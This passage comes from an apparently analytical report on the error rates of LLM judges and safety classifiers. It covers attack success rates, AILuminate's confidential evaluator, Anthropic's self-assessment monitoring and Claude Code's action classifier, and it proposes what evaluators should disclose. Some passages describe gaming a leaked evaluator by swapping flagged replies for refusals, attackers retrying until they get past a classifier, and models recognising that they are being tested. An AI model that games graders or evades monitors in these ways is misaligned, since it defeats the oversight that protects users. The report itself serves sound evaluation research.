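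In the reconstructed table, $R^2$ is 0.49. By Kim's formula, the 270 human labels and 1,440 judge labels, combined optimally, are as informative as about 450 human labels. This gain is useful, but it depends on most of the replies being harmful. With the same two error rates and a prevalence of 2%, $R^2$ would fall to 0.09, and any number of judge labels could replace less than a tenth of the human ones.

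Lee and colleagues also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. If the two error rates are equal and the judge can label unlimited replies, both must be below about 15% in the best case, where half the replies are harmful. If only 5% are harmful, both must be below about 4%. They checked seven judges against human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

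### When the judge puts two models in the wrong order

A judge whose error rates differ between models can give equally safe models different scores, as an earlier example showed. It can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a judge misses 10% of the harmful replies from both model A and model B, but A's style triggers more false alarms:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 10% | 15% |
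| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 2% |
| Reported rate | 19.8% | 15.2% |

Model A is safer than Model B, but the judge's results give it a higher harm rate, 19.8% compared with 15.2%. A's rate includes 9 points of real harm and 10.8 points of false alarms, while B's includes 13.5 points of real harm and 1.7 points of false alarms.

Correcting each model's score with that model's own error rates recovers the true rates of 10% and 15%. Correcting both scores with an average false-alarm rate of 7% gives 15.4% and 9.9%, which widens the gap in the wrong direction from 4.6 points to 5.5. A shared correction cannot change the order of two models, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number.

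*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on real data, using exam questions whose correct answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a large Mistral model acting as judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction for Gemma divided by a number near zero. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but made the gap three times too large.

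Fiedler suggests comparing $1-m-f$, known as Youden's J, between the models before applying the same correction to both. A large difference is a sign that a shared correction may mislead, but it can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still showed Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

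Judges in safety tests may also err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of attacks in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Said and Sani suspected that their Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro, so they had GPT-4o relabel 150 replies. GPT-4o rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, compared with 26% for the Gemini judge. If each model supplied 50 of the replies, the difference is four replies, which is weak evidence of leniency.

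The order of the other two models is also uncertain. GPT-5.1 had an attack success rate of 61.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 59.2%. The gap would be fully explained if the judge missed about four percentage points more of Claude's harmful replies than of GPT-5.1's. A sample of 270 replies, about 90 per model, is far too small to detect such a difference.

### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

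Even exact error rates would not make every pair of scores comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence requires that both rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the test measure those quantities accurately. Judge error and the choice of requests both fall under measurement validity.

Counting rules are a common reason the first condition fails. One attack varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and its developers had concluded that some settings make Llama 2 more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the test with 100 harmful requests and 49 replies per request at each setting. The chance that a single reply counted as a success stayed around 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries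 rose steeply with randomness. Higher randomness spread the successes over more requests without making the average reply more harmful.

Repeatedly sampling responses to unaltered requests gives attack developers a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at high randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Most of the other methods scored below 60%.

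Those 160 requests show how a test can fail the second condition even when the judge makes no errors. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, and no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid answering it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even if a judge detected compliance with all ten perfectly, the resulting rate would be a poor measure of safety, and correcting for judge error would not fix it.

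### When failures are rare

In live products, harmful replies are usually much rarer than in attack tests, and false alarms can far outnumber them. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses prompted language models as judges to check its products' replies for 21 kinds of failure. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, ran the 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases and checked the flags. Only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, a precision of 0.6%. After the team changed the judges, 43 of 88 flags were correct, or 49%.

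Most of the flags were not about safety. The largest groups were for shallow reasoning and writing that sounded like AI. The student-safety judge flagged about 35 cases before the changes and 6 afterwards, but Rohlfs and colleagues don't say how many of those flags were correct.

The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts, so 3,978 false flags is a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. This is lower than the rate in the reconstructed table, yet nearly every flag was wrong. Afterwards the rate was about 0.09%. Even at 1%, the judges would have raised about 520 false flags, compared with 43 real ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't reliably recover the true rate from a test like this. Confirmed failures make up less than 0.1% of the verdicts, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would be larger than the entire confirmed failure rate.

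The team achieved the improvement by choosing a judge model for each task, rewriting the instructions so that only clear failures count, and running many of the judges several times. A judge that is run several times raises a flag only if every run finds a failure, which reduces false alarms but misses more borderline failures. If a single run detects a borderline failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, requiring all three of three runs to agree catches it 51% of the time, and requiring all five of five catches it 33%.

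To check whether the new judges missed more failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 cases with obvious failures, and the judges caught all of them. However, unanimous voting is least likely to miss obvious failures, and nobody labelled the unflagged test cases, so the overall miss rate is unknown. The before-and-after precision figures are only roughly comparable, because fixed rules decided many of the earlier labels and people checked all of the later ones. The team had also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, which probably inflates the second figure.

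A small validation set can hide this problem. *SITO* (2026) describes a test of a commercial text-safety service on deliberately difficult harmless texts. In three of six harm categories, the service raised no false alarms on 115 to 118 English texts. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of a platform's messages were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct.

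A judge's error rates can change suddenly. In MagicSchool's records, the share of replies that passed the factual-accuracy judge fell from 97% to 11% in a day when a vendor upgraded the model behind it. The team found that the replies were no worse than before. Error rates measured on the old version would have been useless for correcting the new one's scores.

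## Evaluators in wide use whose error rates are partly or wholly unpublished, and the reasons

To correct a judge's score, a reader needs the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate on replies like the ones it scored. Some widely used evaluators come with only a written description of their errors, without rates, and others come with error rates measured against another model's labels instead of people's.

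### AILuminate's confidential evaluator

MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade chat systems on 12 kinds of hazard. In version 1.0, a system answers 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and an automatic evaluator decides whether each reply violates MLCommons' written standard. The share of violating replies determines the grade, from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

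The MLCommons evaluator combines the verdicts of several language models, partly to prevent any developer's model from biasing the results towards that developer's systems. The candidates included Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis and ShieldGemma, along with general-purpose Llama and Mistral models. MLCommons does not disclose which models it chose, the fine-tuning data or the rule for combining verdicts.

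Two contractors supplied human labels for fine-tuning, each decided by a majority vote of three raters, and MLCommons uses a small number of human ratings to check the evaluator. The paper's text doesn't give the number of labelled replies or how often the raters agreed. We also found no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the evaluator there, although a chart in the paper shows how evaluator error affects grades. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the evaluator's accuracy only as "acceptable".

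The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how often the evaluator raises false alarms. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, and Ghosh and colleagues write that it therefore has "a high false-unsafe rate", meaning many false alarms. But a questionnaire in the paper's appendix affirms that the evaluator reliably achieves "a low false reject rate", which refers to the same kind of error. Without a number, readers can't tell which description is right. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores and warn that a system's error band can span several grades.

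### What a relative grade can and can't cancel

MLCommons sets every AILuminate grade except Excellent by dividing a system's share of violating replies by that of a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, up to 1.5 Good, up to 3 Fair, and anything higher Poor. Ghosh and colleagues argue that dividing by the reference greatly reduces the effect of the evaluator's bias on grades, because the bias affects the reference too.

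The bias cancels completely only for a system exactly as safe as the reference. As a hypothetical example, suppose the evaluator has a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate on every system.

| | True violating rate | Grade from true ratio | Reported rate | Grade from reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0% | Good (1.0) | 2.9% | Good (1.0) |
| Safer system | 0.2% | Very Good (0.2) | 2.2% | Good (0.75) |
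| Riskier system | 4.0% | Poor (4.0) | 5.7% | Fair (1.95) |

False alarms add almost the same amount to every score, which pulls the ratios between scores toward 1 and makes systems look more alike than they are. If the evaluator raises more false alarms on some systems than on others, the ratios can be too high or too low.

The top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold of 0.1% violating replies, or 12 out of 12,000. If the evaluator had a 2% false-alarm rate, a system that never gave a violating reply would still get about 240 flags. A system could be expected to reach Excellent only if the evaluator's false-alarm rate on its replies was below about 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues describe Excellent as beyond what current systems achieve, but without the false-alarm rate nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the systems rather than the evaluator.

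Readers can work out an upper limit on an evaluator's false-alarm rate from the share of replies it flags, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. If it flags 3% of the replies from a system that is nearly always safe, its false-alarm rate on those replies is at most slightly above 3%. The share flagged doesn't set a similar limit on the miss rate.

### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, describes a Stanford project that ran 24 models through five existing safety benchmarks, partly to fill gaps in what developers report. For example, only three of the 24 models, all from OpenAI, already had a full published result on HarmBench.

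A language model scores the replies in four of the five benchmarks. The exception is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The project lists a harmfulness score for HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of Anthropic red-team attacks. XSTest mixes harmless and harmful prompts, and its score covers both helpfulness and harmfulness.

Running every model through the same procedure makes the scores easier to compare than figures from different developers, but it doesn't remove errors in the judging. The Anthropic set contains 38,961 attacks. If a judge gave a yes-or-no label to one reply for each, and 5% of the replies were truly harmful, sampling error would be about 0.2 percentage points either way, while a 2% false-alarm rate would add 1.9 points to the measured harmful rate. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so a single wrong label would change the result by a full point.

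Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different judges. A HarmBench score, for example, may come from the 13B classifier or from a prompted general-purpose model, and an error rate measured for one can't be used to correct the other's labels. If the judge gives a graded score, a confusion matrix also requires a cut-off above which a reply counts as harmful.

### Graders in laboratories' system cards

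A laboratory reports its tests of a new model in a system card, and these tests can influence whether the model goes on sale. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on some set of tests, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

One error rate can't cover every test in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, includes tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. A grader that reliably recognises a dangerous recipe may be poor at recognising dishonesty.

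The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a grader's scores that readers can use to compare models. The scores concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, rather than harmful replies. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36%.

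These figures show a seven-point gap, but a reader can't tell from them how much of it is real. If both models had a true rate of 36% and the judge made no errors on Opus 5.5, a false-alarm rate of 11% on Mythos 5.2's transcripts would produce the whole gap. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the judge's scores with human scores for transcripts from both models. Cheema also criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete results, and for offering little estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

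Laboratories do publish some information about their graders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on evaluations of the automated monitoring of its internal use of Claude, and another on the scope of its redactions.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Some of the most detailed figures are for production classifiers, which check real customers' conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. The model then writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused it, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

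On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which can itself be wrong, so the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment catches may differ.

Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, or 624. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Any of the 200 it caught would count as false alarms, because the stronger classifier, used as the reference, had labelled them harmless.

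Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so some of its apparent false alarms may be correct. But it may also share many of the reference's misses. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work, explains that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was Claude's teacher during training. Claude therefore tends to miss harm that its teacher misses.

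In the same account's tests of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. If a stronger Claude model also supplied the reference labels in those tests, the rise means that larger models agree with its labels far more often. Larger models are probably more accurate too, but agreement alone can't show by how much.

To work out how often a flag is right, a reader also needs to know what share of conversations the stronger classifier flags. The table assumes a million conversations and a 1% false-alarm rate measured against that classifier.

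| Share flagged by the stronger classifier | Flagged by both | Flagged only by self-assessment | Self-assessment flags that the stronger classifier confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 5% | 39,000 | 9,500 | 80% |

At the lowest share, reviewers would have to read about 14 flagged conversations for each one the stronger classifier confirmed. The priority scores could help them decide which to read first. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also groups flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. Many flags on one account are better evidence than a single flagged conversation.

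### Other production classifiers

Anthropic has published both error rates for at least one classifier in daily use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, often without much attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative in which classifiers check the agent's actions.

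| | False alarms on real traffic (10,000 items) | Misses on real overeager actions (52) | Misses on synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% calculated from the sample sizes Anthropic gives. Anthropic disclosed this rate and still offers the product, so a company can publish an unflattering error rate.

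Other results are harder to convert into error rates. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation more than halved successful attacks by human testers, but used 50% more computation. This is useful evidence about protection against determined attackers, but it isn't a miss rate, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may get past a classifier that catches nearly every attempt. The result also depends on the testers' skill and time.

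A count of flags is even less informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A model that screened this traffic flagged 1,197 transcripts. Even if every flag was wrong, there were only about nine false alarms per million exchanges. The number of dangerous transcripts the model missed can't be determined from the flag count.

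Outsiders can't fill these gaps by testing the classifiers. Mariaccia and colleagues note that they have no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems.

### Why the figures are missing

Owners of evaluators have documented some reasons for withholding information, while other reasons are inferred from how researchers build and report tests. The table separates reasons for withholding the test items or the evaluator from reasons for withholding the four counts of a confusion matrix.

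| Reason | Documented or inferred | Prevents release of items or evaluator? | Prevents release of a confusion matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of expert labels | Documented for benchmarks in general | No | Yes, if nobody has labelled the items |
| Disagreement about harm | Problem documented, effect on publication inferred | No | No |
| Dangerous text | Documented for a redacted safeguards report | Often | No, except perhaps for narrow categories |
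| Fear of gaming | Documented for AILuminate | Yes | No |
| Hidden probabilities | Inferred | No | No, only of calibration figures |
| Model changes | Inferred | No | No, if it names the version |
| Nobody asks for the figures | Inferred | No | No |

Of these reasons, only cost can make it impossible to produce a confusion matrix. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* cites limited budgets for human labels and the expense of having several people rate each item. Misses are especially expensive to measure. If 1% of replies are harmful, people have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen replies to find 200 harmful ones, and three raters per reply would bring the total to 60,000 judgments. Some subjects also need specialist raters. MLCommons commissioned psychiatric experts at Stanford to label replies about self-harm because the average annotator may overlook some unacceptable ones.

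MLCommons must have estimates of both error rates for AILuminate's evaluator, because Ghosh and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on a system's score from them. Cost therefore doesn't explain why the figures are unpublished.

Disagreement over what counts as harmful makes error rates harder to interpret. Under AILuminate's standard, medical advice with a suitable disclaimer is acceptable whether or not it is accurate. A doctor who judged the same reply by its accuracy might label it harmful, so the evaluator's verdict would be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators needed clearer guidelines and more discussion of them. Still, imperfect agreement need not prevent publication. Chao and colleagues published JailbreakBench's error rates along with how often their three experts agreed.

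### The case for withholding

The concern about publishing dangerous text is reasonable, because a useful test of a weapons classifier contains replies that would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic redacted parts of a May 2025 report on its safeguards because they contained details useful to attackers, proprietary information or preliminary analyses. The four counts of true and false positives and negatives contain no instructions. A detailed breakdown is riskier, since attackers who saw that a classifier misses half of all requests in a particular disguise would know which disguise to use.

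MLCommons says it keeps AILuminate's evaluator secret to prevent gaming. Suppose a system gives 50 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator catches 45 of them. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could use it to check every reply before sending, and replace any flagged reply with a refusal. The system would be safer, but it would get a perfect score even though the five harmful replies the evaluator misses would still reach users.

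MLCommons treats the secrecy of its prompts and evaluator as a strength. In its launch announcement, quoted in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), it stressed that the models were tested without prior exposure to the prompts or access to the evaluator. HarmBench's developers, by contrast, released their final judge. They also provide a smaller version for people developing attacks, but this protects the final judge only if those people choose to use the smaller one instead.

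These are good reasons to hide the evaluator's weights, official prompts and labelled replies, but not its overall error rates. A developer who learns that the evaluator has a 2% false-alarm rate still doesn't know which replies it flags by mistake, and can't use the figure to filter or train a system. However, a developer with a poor grade could cite the rate to dispute that grade, which may also discourage publication.

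The same distinction applies to production classifiers. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block conversations as they happened would have lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked learns which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore uses the method in the background, where attackers don't see the verdicts. Anthropic could publish the 78% and 1% figures without losing the benefit of hiding individual verdicts.

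### Hidden probabilities, new versions and missing demand

Some services return a label without a probability. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, a personal blog post, adds that even when token probabilities are available, there is no reason to assume that they are well calibrated. This could explain why expected calibration error and error rates at several thresholds are seldom published for evaluators, but not why a confusion matrix is missing, since that requires only the labels.

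Developers may be reluctant to publish an evaluator's error rate because changes to its models can soon make the figure out of date. MLCommons expects to keep improving AILuminate's individual models and the way it combines them, so an error rate for version 1.0 might not apply to later versions, though it would still apply to the grades that version 1.0 produced. The problem is worse for a service that changes without notice, because even its users may not know which version a published figure describes.

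Finally, the people who review and compare safety tests may not ask for error rates, though the evidence for this is indirect. Kaiyom and colleagues' table of gaps in safety reporting records whether each model has a full result, an outdated one or none, but not how accurate the judge was. AILuminate's questionnaire, an early version of a general tool for assessing benchmarks, includes a question about false alarms, but it can be answered with a yes or no instead of a figure.

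## What an evaluator would have to disclose

Several organisations now ask evaluators to check automated judges' labels against human labels and report the result. Most ask for an agreement figure, which isn't enough to correct a score.

### Existing guidance

In its November 2026 guidance, Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing with a given input, including innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the dose of a drug. The company's advice to applicants for a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects its users is more specific about judges. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to compare their graders with human expert labels and report the agreement, to consider grading with a different model from the ones under test, and to read some transcripts themselves. It also suggests at least 1,000 test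 items for a simple test and 100 for one with long conversations, but it gives no number for human labels.

An agreement figure can hide opposite errors. For *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a trained annotator scored 200 replies from two small open models. The judge gave the same verdict on 80.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.598. Both of these judges would fit those two figures:

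| | Failures according to people | Misses | False alarms | True failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 120 | 29 | 11 | 60% | 51% |
| Strict judge | 102 | 11 | 29 | 51% | 60% |

For an earlier round of validation, the paper gives precision (81.7%) and recall (69.7%) as well as agreement (74.1%). Together, these figures imply a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

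Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Teams first run the judge several times on the same text to see whether its scores vary. They then compare its scores with those of human experts using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most items are fine. Finally, they use more than one judge, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two different models score the same text.

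Consistency is the least informative of these, since a guard model with fixed weights repeats its errors. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a large study in which judges gave consistent scores that did not track the quality they were supposed to measure. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

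*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of setting up a language model as a grader on four sets of expert-graded replies, one of them from HarmBench. A single prompt containing the whole scoring rubric did best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. In several cases it matched non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. Those comparisons used essays and biology answers, though, so they don't show how well non-experts would grade harmful replies. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate their graders against domain experts before using them.

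Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices, and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers machine-graded tests, in which the grader is often a language model, from designing the protocol to debugging the code.

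Medicine has a fuller standard in STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests that dates from 2003 and has had 30 items since its 2015 revision. It asks researchers to report how they selected patients, how severe the patients' disease was, which cut-off they used and whether they chose it in advance. It also asks for the table of test results against the reference standard and the uncertainty of each accuracy figure.

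Nearly all of this applies here if we treat the judge as the test, the reply as the patient and the human label as the reference standard. The analogy is weakest for the human label, because annotators often disagree about harm, whereas a biopsy usually settles whether a tumour is malignant. An evaluator therefore also has to report how often the annotators disagreed.

### The alternative annotator test

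None of this tells an evaluator how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people, who don't agree perfectly with each other either. The researchers, who presented the test at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, ask for at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The procedure is as follows:

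1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the proportion of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$, the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
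5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people label 100 replies as harmful or harmless, and the judge gives the same label as the first person on 85. On the 15 replies where they differ, the other two people both agree with the judge on eight, both agree with the first person on four, and disagree with each other on three. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.96 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the t-statistic is −4.0, and the judge easily wins against the first person.

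When harm is rare, the basic version of the test can pass a judge that misses every harmful reply. If the three annotators agree on all 100 replies, five of which are harmful, and the judge labels everything harmless, it ties with each person on 95 replies and loses on five, so $\rho^f$ is 0.95 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The gap of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.1 (p is about 0.01), so the judge wins against all three people. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels in an appendix, and a safety evaluator would nearly always need it.

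A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles this case better. It repeatedly draws random samples of items, takes three or more human labels for each item, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than a small margin, by default a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panel's may therefore fall to 0.45. In the example above, people never disagree, so the test allows no loss of agreement. The judge that labels everything harmless would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail.

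The newer test also works when different people label different items, which is common in crowdsourcing. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets covering many kinds of task. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each judge used the best of five prompting methods. Some of that increase may be luck, since picking the best of several results tends to overstate performance. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a judge passed.

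A judge that passes either test is roughly as good as one more annotator, which is a sensible minimum. But a pass doesn't give the judge's miss rate or false-alarm rate, so it can't be used to correct a score.

### Twenty obvious replies

A judge can also do well because its validation set is easy. In the self-published preprint *The Epistemic Crisis in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wedd tested seven general-purpose models of 4 to 30 billion parameters as graders on 20 replies, ten plain refusals and ten plainly harmful. Six of the seven labelled all 20 correctly.

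The seventh, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, made four mistakes. It classified a bomb-making tutorial as a type of refusal. It also rated a script for sending threatening messages as only partial compliance, citing "extensive caveats and warnings" that the reply didn't contain.

A perfect score on ten harmful replies is weak evidence of accuracy, even on obvious cases. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is 0% to 28%. Two of the graders with perfect scores, both Gemma models, had each labelled a clear refusal as compliance in Wedd's earlier work.

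On less obvious replies, the two graders that agreed most often gave the same label 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.320. The comparison had no human labels, and the grading scheme has up to five categories, which makes agreement harder. Still, if each reply has one correct label, at least one grader was wrong on the 46% of replies where they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 23%.

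Six perfect scores out of seven are hard to reconcile with Wedd's conclusion that open graders systematically misclassify unambiguous replies. Wedd's recommendation that every benchmark publish its grader's confusion matrix is better supported. Wedd also suggests reporting the grader's error as a margin, such as "45% ± 7%" for a grader that misclassifies 15% of refusals, but this treats a bias as random scatter. If such a grader wrongly flagged 15% of harmless replies and caught every harmful one, a reported 45% would mean a true rate of 35%, which is outside the margin.

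### A minimum disclosure

Taken together, these proposals and the cases in earlier sections suggest nine things that an evaluator should publish.

An evaluator would first have to disclose the judge's exact version, prompt, policy and threshold. The whole policy matters because a judge's verdict on one rule can change when other rules are added. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 about a reply that told a parent melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. The judge found a violation when given only a rule against regulated advice, but none when given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule. Every model they tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. An evaluator who validates a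 judge one rule at a time and then runs it with the full policy will therefore probably underestimate how many violations it misses.

An evaluator would also have to disclose how the judge produces its score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares a Claude grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Claude's grades came from token probabilities and GPT-5's from its written answer, so the researchers could not match the two confidence thresholds exactly.

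The evaluator would also have to disclose the four counts of the confusion matrix, broken down by harm category and by tested model. Miss rates can differ widely between categories, as Llama Guard 2's did, and correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can rank the models in the wrong order.

A reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose the validation items. The same judge can have very different error rates on a random sample of the test replies, a balanced selection, and a set of only the replies that another judge had flagged. The evaluator should also state what share of the items are plain refusals, since these are the easiest replies to label.

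The evaluator should report how many people labeled each item, what training and instructions they received, and how often they agreed before anyone resolved their disagreements.

Each rate needs an interval. Anthropic encourages researchers to publish a standard error with every evaluation score. NIST has demonstrated a more elaborate statistical model on the scores of 22 language models. The three benchmarks in NIST's example have fixed correct answers, so a judge's errors hardly affect the scores. They do affect the results of a safety test, so the interval there should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

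Confidence calibration matters only if someone uses the judge's probabilities, for instance to choose which replies a person should check. In that case the evaluator should report the expected calibration error (ECE) and the number of bins used to compute it.

The evaluator should also disclose any known overlap between the judge's training data and the validation items. If the training data is secret, saying so is better than leaving the matter out.

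If an evaluator publishes its verdict on each item, other people can recalculate everything else. The page for Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* provides item-level results for 995 prompts and 81 models, including the judge's intermediate ratings. Anyone who added human labels to a sample of these results could measure the judge's errors without running any models.

Finally, an evaluator would have to disclose the date of its most recent validation, because error rates measured before a change of judge, policy or tested model may no longer apply.

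Few evaluators will manage all nine at once. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends that developers publish its checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. The same rule would work here, because readers can at least allow for a gap that the evaluator admits.

### How many labels

The number of labels depends on how precisely one wants to know the miss rate. To estimate a miss rate $m$ to within a margin $h$ either way with 95% confidence, one needs about

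$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, m(1-m)}{h^2}$$

harmful replies. With a miss rate near 10% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140. The table also shows how many random replies people would have to read to find them.

| True miss rate | Harmful replies needed for ±5 points | Random replies to read if 20% are harmful | If 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 365 | 3,650 |
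| 10% | 139 | 695 | 6,950 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,230 | 12,300 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,925 | 19,250 |

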